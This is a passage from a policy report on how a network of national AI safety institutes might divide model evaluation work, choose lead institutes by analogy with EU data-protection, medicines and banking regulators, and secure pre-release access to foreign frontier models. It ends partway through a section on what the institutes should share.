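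This complicates the case for sharing test software, which is otherwise one of the easiest ways to save money. DSIT describes Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation platform, as an international reference point. If many institutes run their tests on it, an error in the platform could mislead them all. They can avoid this without each building a platform. The second team can use the common software but write its own tasks and scoring rules, and run some of the tasks with a much larger computing budget.

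The members could also measure the overlap by having two institutes test models already known to have certain abilities, without conferring, and counting how many of the first institute's misses the second repeats. If it repeats close to 60% of them, the second institute should change its methods before it tests anything else.

Repeating a test costs money and also makes false alarms more likely. If each test raises a false alarm 5% of the time and either alarm is enough to trigger action, two independent tests will raise one nearly 10% of the time. So when one team's test raises an alarm, a second team should check that particular finding. This is usually quick, because the first team can show the second exactly what the model did. To check a result of "nothing found", the second team has to do its own search.

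### Deciding what deserves the effort

Institutes also need to decide whether a test is worth running at all. France's institute, INESIA, addressed this question in its 2026 paper for the Network. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators with limited time, computing power, access and expertise should first establish which decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. They should then begin with light tests, go deeper only where those find a signal, and report the limitations clearly.

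The first part of this advice would remove much duplication. If a government would do the same thing whatever a second test found, its institute can skip the test and read someone else's report. The advice to start with light tests is riskier, given the British warning about such tests. A light test that finds something is a good reason to look harder, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety, especially for abilities that appear only when a model has plenty of computing power. For the gravest risks, institutes should use light tests to decide what to examine first, but shouldn't skip a fuller examination because a light test found nothing.

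Adan and colleagues proposed that the institutes bring to the Network topics that are urgent and important for safety, that suit their technical skills, and on which they would achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts. They would leave out the question of how much risk is acceptable, because it depends more on values than on evidence. A test of cyber safeguards in Bengali fits these criteria well, because it needs evaluation skills and a member with the language skills can work with one that knows how to test safeguards.

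The criteria do not determine how many institutes should do a given piece of work. Two institutes can achieve more together than separately by pooling staff on one test, or by running different tests and comparing the results. The calculation above helps in choosing between these two approaches.

### A rule for sorting tasks

The members can sort most tasks by asking these questions in order.

1. Would the right answer differ from one country to another? If so, the work belongs everywhere, and each member does its own.
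2. If the answer would be the same, would a wrong "nothing found" do great harm, and can a second team work in a genuinely different way? If both are true, two institutes do it.
3. In all other cases one institute does it and the rest use the result.

| How often | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | Testing in official languages, checking systems the government buys, deciding how much risk to accept |
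| Twice | Cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests of the most capable new models |
| Once | Test software, a Bengali test, routine tests of weaker models |

Some tasks marked "everywhere" don't need to be repeated in every country. French is an official language of both France and Canada, so one of them can test a model's French for both. Evaluations for government purchasing are harder to share, because each government buys different systems and connects them to its own records. CAISI has an agreement to support these evaluations with the agency that buys for the American federal government, and no other member could do this work in CAISI's place.

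Each task done by only one institute needs a standby, because after the events of 2026 no member should assume that an institute which publishes today will be free to publish next year. A second institute should hold the software and instructions, and should know that it will take over if the first stops publishing. Appointing a standby takes little effort, though choosing the institute that does the work in the first place is a separate problem.

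Some tasks will still end up in the wrong group, and the members can watch for signs of this. If users or outside researchers keep finding abilities that the only tester missed, the task needs a second team. If a safeguard passes one institute's test but fails in another country's language, the members have treated a local question as a common one. If every member tests the same thing at home and the results differ by no more than chance, one member can do it for all.

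It is harder to tell when a second test has become unnecessary. If two institutes have tested a dozen models and the second has never changed the conclusion, the first may be good at its job, or both may miss the same things. The members can find out by checking whether anyone discovered a dangerous ability after release that both institutes had missed. If not, they can try dropping the second test for a while. If so, they should keep two teams and give the second one different tasks, different tools or more computing power.

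## Choosing which institute leads

When a task needs only one or two institutes, the members have to decide which ones. An institute that runs a task for several others is called the lead authority. European regulators have chosen lead authorities by the company's location, by expertise and by the company's preference. For some very large companies, the EU has given the job to a central supervisor instead. These methods differ widely in how long cases take and how evenly they spread the work.

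### Location and the Irish bottleneck

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under *Article 56 Competence of the lead supervisory authority* (2016), the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment (the home authority) leads on cross-border data handling. An authority in another country where the company operates (a host authority) may deal with a case itself if the case concerns only an establishment in its country or substantially affects people only there.

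The rule settles in advance who will lead and gives each company one main regulator that comes to know it well. But it assigns work according to where companies put their offices, whether or not the authority there can handle it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads on all of them. It had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29 million that year.

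According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ireland has been lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints since 2018 and has concluded 1,519 of them, or 79%. People in other countries lodged about two-thirds of the complaints with their own authorities, which passed them on. In 2025 Ireland concluded 208 complaints, 43% more than the year before, but received 315. The share concluded was 82% a year earlier, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 Annual Report* (2025). At the 2025 rate, clearing the 408 open complaints would take about two years even if no more arrived.

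Large investigations take longer. Ireland issued seven final decisions in cross-border cases in 2025 and had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year. It also issued 88 provisional decisions in such cases, so the pace may rise. The largest case of the year, about TikTok's transfers of Europeans' data to China, began in September 2021 and ended in April 2025 with a fine of €530 million.

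Critics call Ireland a bottleneck for all of Europe. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. That year the European Parliament asked the European Commission to start legal proceedings against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly.

The Irish authority can point to €4.04 billion in fines since 2018. It argues that an amicable settlement is often the best outcome for the person who complained, and notes that companies increasingly challenge its inquiries in court, which is a reason to prepare cases carefully. Of the 208 cross-border complaints Ireland concluded in 2025, 163 ended in amicable settlements and only six in decisions, according to the law firm Matheson's summary, *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). Critics can answer that settlements leave the law unclear. A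 settlement may get one person's data deleted without establishing whether the company must change how it handles everyone else's.

McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, a law firm's summary, counts 1,299 procedures under the lead-authority system across the EU in 2025, up from 982 in 2024, and 572 of them led to final decisions. But the cases with the most money at stake remain concentrated in a few countries. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that European authorities imposed €1.1 billion in fines in 2025. Ireland accounted for nearly €531 million with only four fines, and France for €486 million with 84.

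Ireland's difficulties show what can happen when an authority cannot decline a case and no other authority can easily take it over, though they do not prove that every home authority would be slow. The EU has since adopted a regulation that sets deadlines, and a board of all the authorities can overrule a lead authority on disputed points, but neither remedy transfers cases to a less busy authority.

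### Expertise and bidding

EU drug regulators choose a lead for each product. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU can apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The members of its committee for human medicines, the CHMP, come from national agencies. One member leads the assessment as rapporteur, with a team of experts, and another usually serves as co-rapporteur, with a separate team.

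EMA's *Procedural advice* on appointing rapporteurs (2025) contains the rules. Members volunteer, and the committee's chair chooses between them based on each team's scientific competence, experience, system for checking quality and ability to deliver reports on time. If the bids are about equally good, the chair considers each country's existing workload and tries to spread assignments evenly. A team can include experts from several countries, so a small agency can contribute a statistician without taking on a whole assessment.

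A member who coordinated scientific advice to a company about a medicine should not normally assess that medicine later. The chair can make an exception if nobody else has comparable expertise, but only for one of the two posts. Institutes need a similar rule. An institute that has helped a developer design a model's safeguards may be slow to notice what those safeguards miss, so another institute should at least share the lead.

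EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes the fixed timetable that the assessment follows once the company has applied. The first reports are due on day 80, according to EMA's template, *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2022).

| Working time used | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 80 | The two teams finish separate reports |
| Day 120 | After peer review, the committee merges the reports and sends the company questions |
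| Day 180 | The committee updates the report and usually asks more questions |
| Day 210 | The committee adopts its opinion, by majority if it cannot reach consensus |

The clock stops while the company prepares its answers. These pauses averaged 159 days in 2025, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). After the opinion, the European Commission has up to 67 days to decide whether to authorise the medicine. In EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the average time from the start of the assessment to the Commission's decision was 421 days, 13 fewer than in 2024. Medicines on the accelerated track took 209 days.

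If a company contests the opinion, the committee appoints a different rapporteur, and if necessary a different co-rapporteur, to examine the objections within 60 days. This keeps the original teams from judging complaints about their own work.

The assignments are spread widely. From 2013 to 2022, Germany and Britain each held 8% of the rapporteur and co-rapporteur posts; France, the Netherlands and Sweden 7% each; and Italy and Spain 6% each, according to figures that Francois, Remuzat and Iyer published through the consultancy Inizio. They say these countries held the "vast majority" of the posts, but the shares add up to about half. In 2024, 26 countries had some part in assessments, if only by supplying experts to another country's team, according to the map of assignments in EMA's *Annual Report 2024*.

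Small countries compete for the work. Denmark has little more than 1% of the EU's population but held 6% of the posts in 2024, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Centralised authorisation procedure 2024*, and 7% in the first half of 2025. The agency says it wants the "greatest possible influence on decisions regarding new medicinal products". National agencies also receive part of the fees that companies pay. AI safety institutes have no fees to share, so bidding would have to rely more on prestige and experience, and dull tasks might attract no bids. Under EMA's rules for reviewing disputed medicines, the chair proposes someone if nobody volunteers.

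Having two teams also makes it easier to replace a lead. When Britain left the EU, EMA had to find new rapporteurs for all the medicines British experts had led on. *Brexit*, a news item for drug manufacturers, reports that the co-rapporteur became rapporteur for most kinds of medicine, up to a limit of ten products per national agency. Generic medicines went to newer member states that wanted more of the work. A standby institute could take over from a lead as the co-rapporteurs did.

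A second team is not always worth having. Since March 2025, the EMA has been piloting a single rapporteur for certain biosimilars, close copies of biological medicines that regulators already know well. This fits the argument for having two teams test the most capable new models and one team test weaker ones.

### The company's choice

Many medicines, including most generics, do not go through EMA's central procedure. Under the decentralised procedure, a company applies to several EU countries at once and asks one of them to act as the reference country. That country's agency has 120 days to draft an assessment, and the others then have 90 days to accept it. They can refuse only if they see a potential serious risk to public health.

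Companies may look for a lenient agency, and agencies have a reason to attract them because they earn fees from the work. The sociologists John Abraham and Graham Lewis argued in *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (2000) that national agencies were competing for the industry's business by approving medicines faster, and that this could weaken their scrutiny.

Their argument gives good reason to expect agencies to compete on speed, but weaker reason to expect leniency, because a fast agency may have more staff or better procedures. Companies also have innocent reasons for choosing an agency, such as its experience with a type of medicine or the date on which it can start. Researchers could test for leniency by comparing how often other agencies raised serious objections to each reference country's drafts, and how often safety problems appeared after approval. If the popular agencies did worse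 on both measures for similar medicines, companies would probably be choosing them for leniency.

The other countries' right to object limits the damage a lenient agency can do. If the countries cannot settle an objection among themselves, it goes to EMA's committee. There the reference country's member becomes rapporteur and a member from an objecting country becomes co-rapporteur, so both sides examine the evidence. This protection depends on the other countries' authorities reading the draft closely, which they are less likely to do when they trust the reference country or have too much other work.

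Choosing by location does not remove the company's influence either, because a company may consider the local regulator when deciding where to put its European headquarters. But moving a headquarters is expensive, while naming a different reference country for the next medicine costs almost nothing.

### A central supervisor

The EU moved away from national leads for the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's December 2020 proposal for the Digital Services Act left the home country mainly in charge and let the Commission step in. Under the final law, the Commission alone enforces these platforms' special duties, such as assessing the risks they pose to society, and shares enforcement of their other duties with the home country.

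Experience with the GDPR probably strongly influenced this change. The governments agreed to it in 2021, when complaints about Irish enforcement were at their height, and a home-country rule would have sent many of the same companies to Ireland again. The link to the GDPR is weaker for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, sole power to enforce the rules for developers of these models. The Act's preamble justifies this as a way to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level, and few national authorities had much of that expertise. The Irish experience may have made governments more willing to accept a central supervisor, but the shortage of national experts would have been a sufficient reason by itself.

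A central supervisor does not have to wait for a home authority, but it can still be slow. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. That was quicker than Ireland's TikTok case, though two cases under different laws are too few for a firm comparison. Centralisation also leaves no other authority to take the lead when the supervisor is short of staff or under political pressure.

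### Who would lead on a new American model

Suppose an American developer will release a model in six weeks and lets the institutes test its cyber skills beforehand. The table shows how each method would work if the Network adopted it. In the last row, the supervisor is the EU's AI Office because the Network has no central body.

| Method | Lead | Who checks | If the lead is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
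| Location | The American institute | Members that receive its results | The others wait, or test after release |
| Expertise and bids | Probably Britain | A second institute with its own team | The second institute's report is available |
| Developer's choice | Whichever institute the developer prefers | Members that read the lead's draft | The developer may release the model anyway |
| Central supervisor | The AI Office, for the EU only | No member outside the EU | The other members rely on their own tests |

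Choosing by location would put the American institute in charge of nearly every leading closed model, although it is much smaller than Britain's and no longer publishes its research. This would concentrate responsibility more than the GDPR does in Ireland. Chinese models would have no lead institute, because China is not a member. The GDPR has the same gap, since a company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority and must deal with each country's authority separately.

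Letting the developer choose the lead is close to how pre-release testing already works. Most institutes have no power to demand a model, so a developer can give it to one and refuse another. The members cannot remove this choice by adopting a rule, but they can limit it by agreeing that the developer may choose the lead from a short list of qualified institutes, while the Network chooses the second tester. A developer that wanted a lenient lead would then also face a team it had not picked. If it refused to let that team in, the lead's report should state that nobody checked its work.

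Bidding suits the institutes best, since it matches work to skill and lets an institute decline what it cannot do. But the EMA's version is too slow to copy directly. The agency can start looking for a rapporteur seven months before a company applies, whereas the institutes may hear of a new model only weeks before its release. The institutes could instead bid once a year for standing roles, such as lead and second tester for cyber skills, so that both teams would already know their jobs when a developer offered a model.

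The Network's coordinator is the natural choice to decide between the bids, but Britain holds that role and would be among the strongest bidders for almost everything. Another member should decide whenever the coordinator's own institute has applied.

The institutes could scale EMA's 210-day timetable down to the six weeks. The two teams' separate first reports would then be due on about day 16, and the developer would receive questions on day 24. If the lead had produced nothing by day 16, the second institute would take over, using its own report as the draft. This would work only if both teams had access from the beginning, because a second institute that had waited for the lead's draft would have no report of its own to use.

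Under the location rule, the home institute can still be the developer's usual contact and help arrange secure access while another institute runs the test. The members should also borrow the GDPR's exception for local matters. If a model's safeguards fail only in Korean, South Korea's institute should handle the problem without waiting for the lead institute.

### Judging an allocation

Whichever method the members choose, they can check how well it works from a few simple records, such as each member's share of leads. This share needs weighting by importance, because an institute with two of twelve assignments could still be testing the year's two most capable models. In EMA's system, the largest share over ten years was 8%, but that was among about thirty countries. With ten members of very different sizes, some will inevitably hold much more. A 40% share would be tolerable if the institute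 met its deadlines and another could replace it, but worrying otherwise.

The time to a first draft is a better measure of speed than the time to a final report, because it depends less on how long the developer takes to answer questions. Members should count from the day the lead gets access to the model and record any pauses separately. By EMA's figures, an assessment with a 210-day limit takes twice that long on average when the pauses and the European Commission's decision are included.

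The members should also compare how many tasks each lead receives in a year with how many it finishes. Ireland's backlog grew by 107 complaints in 2025, even though its 79% looks respectable. The count of finished tasks should separate full reports from tests that the lead abandoned or settled informally with the developer. Otherwise, an institute could improve its record by closing difficult cases early.

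The standby institute can check whether the lead is replaceable by running one of the lead's tests each year from the written instructions and recording how many days it takes. If it has to ask the lead for help, the instructions are not good enough yet.

Shopping is harder to detect. The members can count the serious flaws that the lead missed and the second tester found, then compare cases where the developer chose the lead with cases where the Network did. With only a handful of models a year, this will not give a reliable answer quickly, and developers may choose different institutes for different kinds of model, which could skew the comparison. But if the second tester keeps finding more missed flaws when the developer chose the lead, the Network should shorten the list of institutes that developers can choose from.

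## Getting access to models based in another country

An institute that leads on a task still needs access to the model. American companies make most of the leading closed models, so the other nine members depend on foreign developers for access. In 2026 Britain found that it also depended on the American government.

### The dispute over British testing

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new models from the American developer Anthropic: Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards. Anthropic then cut off all its customers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). The department lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it.

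On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations. The Financial Times reported that, for the first time with a major model, Britain's AI Security Institute had not received it before release, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 on 10 September, after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1.

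On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked it to three more models that the companies had released two days earlier. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision.

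Much of this story rests on unnamed officials.

| Event | On the record | From unnamed officials or newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Britain does not get Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic announced a release to American organisations only; the British institute's director acknowledged the lack of access | That no developer had withheld a major model before |
| White House request | No reply from the White House; no comment from OpenAI or Anthropic | Politico's report, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg |
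| Reversal | No immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic | The Telegraph's report |

Accounts also differ on how firm the request was. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while most reports used "asked". Citing The Telegraph, Butcher credited the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

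Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. British testers may have been without Anthropic's newest model for longer, since 40 days passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and the reported reversal.

The US government wanted to review the models first so that it could secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official also told Politico that the models came from American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British test of GPT-6 Astra could fit such a policy if American testers had finished first. Anthropic did not explain why it withheld Mythos 5.1, but wrote that it was working with the US government to widen access to domestic and international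 partners.

British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist to please the administration. In public, a government spokesperson said only that the risks cross borders and no country can tackle them alone. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought that early testing by a British-led group could look to Washington like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent".

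The American reason is a fair argument for going first, because a model that can break into computer systems should help the defenders of those systems before many other people can use it. But this argument justifies delaying access by days or weeks, not refusing it, and giving access to a small team of government testers is much less risky than a general release.

Some access has clearly resumed or continued. On 1 December the British institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on its hardest simulated network. Both models broke into the network in every completed run (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off. That would normally need the developer's help, so OpenAI is evidently cooperating. The institute expects to test other developers' models in future,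 but this doesn't show whether Anthropic has resumed sharing its models before release.

### When a blocked institute looks like a free-rider

Suppose Britain leads on cyber tests and has promised the other members four a year. If the American government blocks two of them, Britain delivers half of what it promised, and its record looks the same as that of an institute that neglected its work. The members need to record refused access separately from unfinished work. An institute should be able to show when it asked for the model and what answer it got, or institutes will use lack of access as an excuse for work they could have done. While it waits, an institute can take on other work, such as testing open models, which needs nobody's permission.

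A ban like the one in June shuts out all nine non-American members at once, so a foreign standby institute doesn't solve this problem. The only member that could have stood in for Britain was the American institute, which has since stopped publishing its research. If it also keeps its results from the other members, they will learn nothing about a blocked model until its developer releases it more widely.

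Testing after release is a poor substitute for testing before it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards to attack, and that it had changed its defences because of what they found.

### What gives an institute access

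Most access depends on voluntary agreements with AI companies. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Britain's pre-release access rests on such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. The American institute also relies on them. In May 2026 the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which officials said they had renegotiated from earlier ones made under President Biden (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*, 2026).

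The British and American institutes had also agreed in April 2024 to share access to models, according to UK AISI. That did not prevent the dispute, perhaps because the president's staff, not the American institute, made the request, and an agreement between two technical offices does little to restrain them.

The United States has since added a voluntary framework. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. Officials had reportedly planned on 90 days at first but shortened the period after lobbying (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). By early August the White House had finished a framework under the order for testing whether models can hack (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). As of 9 September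 the administration had declined to publish it (Semafor, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026), so other institutes could not check whether it provided for sharing access.

Companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a list of customers that the government helped to choose, after federal officials pressed it to delay the release. Soon afterwards, in July, a White House official told Quartz (2026) that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". But a company that has seen the government cut off a rival's foreign customers has good reason to agree when the government makes a request.

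Among the members, only the EU's AI Office has a legal right to examine models. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can request the source code or access through the developer's interface, and appoint outside experts to evaluate the model. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties did. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

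| Basis | Can it force a developer to give access? | Does it cover unreleased models? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | In use in Britain and the United States |
| American testing framework | No | Yes, for American officials | Complete by August |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Mostly no | In force since 2 August |

The EU's power applies to models that a developer puts on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before that point. Since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the AI Office would have had difficulty demanding access to it. A government that keeps a model within its own country can therefore keep it out of reach of the strongest law any member has. The EU agency that got access to Mythos 5 did so through negotiation.

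### Bank supervisors and the problem of the home authority

Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar dependence on other countries since the 1970s. After the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974 and caused losses abroad, the central banks of the leading economies set up a committee in Basel. In 1975 it produced the Basel Concordat, a set of principles for dividing supervision between home and host authorities so that no foreign branch or subsidiary would escape it. For a branch, the home authority would mainly check whether the whole bank could cover its losses, and the host authority would check whether the branch had enough cash to pay what it owed from day to day. The committee revised the Concordat in 1983, after the collapse of Italy's Banco Ambrosiano, to make home authorities look at a banking group's worldwide business as a whole.

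The Concordat wasn't binding, and it assumed that every bank had a home authority able to supervise it, which the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) did not. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg's supervisor was responsible for a group that did almost all its business elsewhere. Until 1987, BCCI also used different auditors for its two main banks, so neither auditor saw all the accounts.

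In the late 1980s, several supervisors formed a college for BCCI, a group that met to exchange information about the bank. No one in it had both a full view of the bank and the power to act everywhere. In June 1991 the auditors Price Waterhouse reported extensive fraud to the Bank of England, and on 5 July supervisors in several countries closed BCCI.

The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards. Every international bank was to have a home authority capable of supervising the whole group and entitled to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. A bank that wanted to open abroad would need the consent of both its home authority and the host authority. If a host authority judged that a bank did not meet these standards, it could restrict the bank or keep it out. Hosts could therefore protect themselves when the home authority was weak, because a bank that wanted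 to enter the market had to show that it was properly supervised.

Supervisors kept using colleges after BCCI collapsed, and colleges spread after the 2008 financial crisis, when the G20 governments asked for one for every major cross-border financial group. They cost little to run and help supervisors get to know one another before a crisis. The institutes could copy them by forming a small group for each large developer, chaired by its home institute. But members of a college learn only what other members know and are willing to share. If the American institute had no access to one of Anthropic's models, or had orders not to discuss it, the members of a college for Anthropic would have little to discuss.

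The members would also need to agree on which institute is a developer's home institute. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so both countries could claim it. Without a clear rule, a developer could end up like the bank BCCI, which had several supervisors but no proper home authority. For pre-release access, the home should be the country whose government can stop the developer from sharing the model. For Google DeepMind, that is probably the United States.

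### How American inspectors reached Chinese auditors

A home government can refuse access openly, as China did in auditing. A 2002 American law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American exchanges. China kept the inspectors out for years, citing its sovereignty and the risk to state secrets, while Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York.

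| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | The two sides agree to share some documents for enforcement cases, but not to allow inspections |
| December 2020 | A new American law threatens a trading ban on companies whose auditors escape inspection for three years in a row |
| December 2021 | The PCAOB formally finds that it cannot inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong |
| August 2022 | The two sides sign an agreement on inspections |
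| September–November 2022 | Inspectors examine eight audits by two firms, working in Hong Kong |
| December 2022 | The PCAOB withdraws its finding; Congress shortens the three years to two |
| May 2023 | The PCAOB publishes its inspection reports |

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020 followed a fraud at the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, which had invented about $300 million in sales. The law put pressure on the listed companies, although their government was the one refusing inspections. More than 200 Chinese companies were listed in the United States, and China wanted most of them to stay there. Years of negotiation before the law had produced no regular inspections, but the two countries signed an agreement 20 months after it passed.

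According to the American account, the agreement gave the PCAOB sole discretion over which firms and audits to inspect, access to complete, unredacted audit papers, and the right to interview the firms' staff. The Chinese account gave more emphasis to Chinese officials' role, including passing on the papers and attending the interviews. Each side could present the same agreement at home as a success. The PCAOB tested the agreement by carrying out inspections before it withdrew its finding.

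The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, including all four by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and three of the four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In all seven, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts. Eight audits are too few to judge Chinese auditing in general, and inspectors deliberately choose risky cases, but the results suggest that the years without inspection harmed audit quality.

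China may also have limited what the inspectors could see. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost and effort of the listing, but leaving also made American inspectors less likely to see their most sensitive papers. A developer or its government could similarly respond to a testing rule by keeping the most dangerous model off the market where the rule applies.

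### Levers for an institute without a large market

The American threat worked because losing the listings would have hurt China more than admitting the inspectors. Among the Network's members, only the EU and the United States have a comparable market and a way to use it as leverage. If Kenya demanded access to every new model as a condition of sale, developers could choose not to sell there.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a testing law in early December, arguing that Britain might lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

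Reynolds's worry is reasonable, though a developer with many British customers would probably think hard before leaving. A bigger problem is that a British law could not overrule an American export ban. If the US government forbade a developer to share a model with foreigners, Britain could punish the developer only by keeping the released version from the British public. That would influence the White House only if it cared about the lost sales.

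The Trump administration does seem to care about exports in general. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* points out that the administration's AI strategy aims to spread American AI around the world, and that the June ban undercut this by strengthening other countries' distrust of American technology. Several members could use this interest in exports by agreeing that their governments will buy a new model only if at least one institute outside its home country has tested it before release. Governments can usually set conditions for their own purchases more easily than they can regulate a whole market, and a rule shared by Britain, Japan, Canada and others would matter more to a developer than a rule in any one of them.

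The threat would be weakest for the models that matter most. In June foreign governments and companies wanted Mythos 5 partly to find weaknesses in their own defences, and a government that refused to use such a model would have hurt itself. The threat is more believable for ordinary office assistants, because a government can choose another product, so the condition should cover a developer's whole range. A developer that withheld its strongest model from testers would then risk losing its much larger sales of routine models.

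A single institute's best way to get access is to be useful to developers. Developers gave Britain their models without a legal duty to do so because its testers found flaws the developers wanted to fix. A smaller institute can offer narrower tests, such as attacks on safeguards in Korean or Swahili, and ask for access in return. This works less well on a developer's home government, which doesn't get the repaired product to sell and may prefer to use its own testers. Diplomacy is also unpredictable. Britain's lobbying reportedly failed in June and succeeded in October.

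### An access clause

Since the American government insists on going first, the other members could accept this and ask in return for a time limit that leaves them enough time to test. Under its order, the American government asks for 30 days before general release. If American officials used all 30 days and the other institutes waited for them to finish, those institutes would receive the model on the same day as the public.

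In the earlier example, a developer offers its model six weeks (42 days) before release. If the lead and the second tester follow the proportions of the European drug timetable, they need to finish their first reports by about day 16 (80/210 of the time).

| Days for the home authority alone | Days left for the others | First reports due after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 16 days |
| 10 | 32 | 12 days |
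| 15 | 27 | 10 days |
| 30 | 12 | 5 days |

Ten days seems a workable starting point. Five days is probably too short for a serious first report on a new model's cyber skills, especially if the testers have to adapt their software to it. A ten-day clause could read as follows.

1. When a developer offers an unreleased model to any member government, that government tells the home authority and the Network's coordinator the planned release date.
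2. The home authority may test the model alone for up to ten days.
3. On the eleventh day the developer may give the model to the lead institute and the second tester, both on the same day. It does not need a further permission.
4. The home authority may extend its period once, by five days, if it gives a reason in writing. A flaw in its own country's systems that engineers are still repairing would be a good reason.
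5. If the home government still refuses, its own institute runs the lead's tests from the lead's written instructions and reports the results to the lead.
6. The coordinator records the refusal, and the blocked institute's promised work falls away until it gets access.

The third term is the most important because it treats silence as consent. In September the developers had to wait for the government to change its mind, and the government had no deadline. The fifth term gives the other members some evidence even during a ban, though the lead would have to trust the American institute to run the tests properly and report the results. How much of that report the other members could see is a separate question.

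The clause should also cover models that only selected customers can use. For these models, the release date should be the date any outside customer first gets access. Otherwise a developer could release a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and never reach a general release date from which to count.

Someone with authority over the whole government has to sign the clause, since the 2024 agreement between the two institutes did not bind the White House. Even then, the clause would be a political promise, which an administration could break or override with export controls. It would also require much more of the United States than of any other country, because most of the models are American.

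Washington still has some reason to accept, because the other members would recognize its right to go first and its developers would get free testing from the best-funded institute in the Network. If the administration mainly wants time to secure American systems, a fixed head start gives it most of what it wants. If it refuses any time limit, the other members should assume that access can end with any new model, and put more of their money into testing open models and released ones.

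## Deciding what to share and with whom

An institute that has tested a model has results, test questions, software and confidential information from the developer that other institutes might want. In 2024 the members planned to share results only "as appropriate", and in February 2026 UK AISI still listed what to share as an open question. Institutes that share too little leave others to repeat their work or go without it, but sharing too much may let criminals learn from a leak and lead developers to stop offering their models.

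### Thurnherr's procedure

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed a way to make these decisions. The proposal was written for the British and American institutes, which were closest to the leading developers. An institute starts with information that would help other members and then takes these steps.

1. Ask whether any of it is proprietary, such as a developer's trade secrets.
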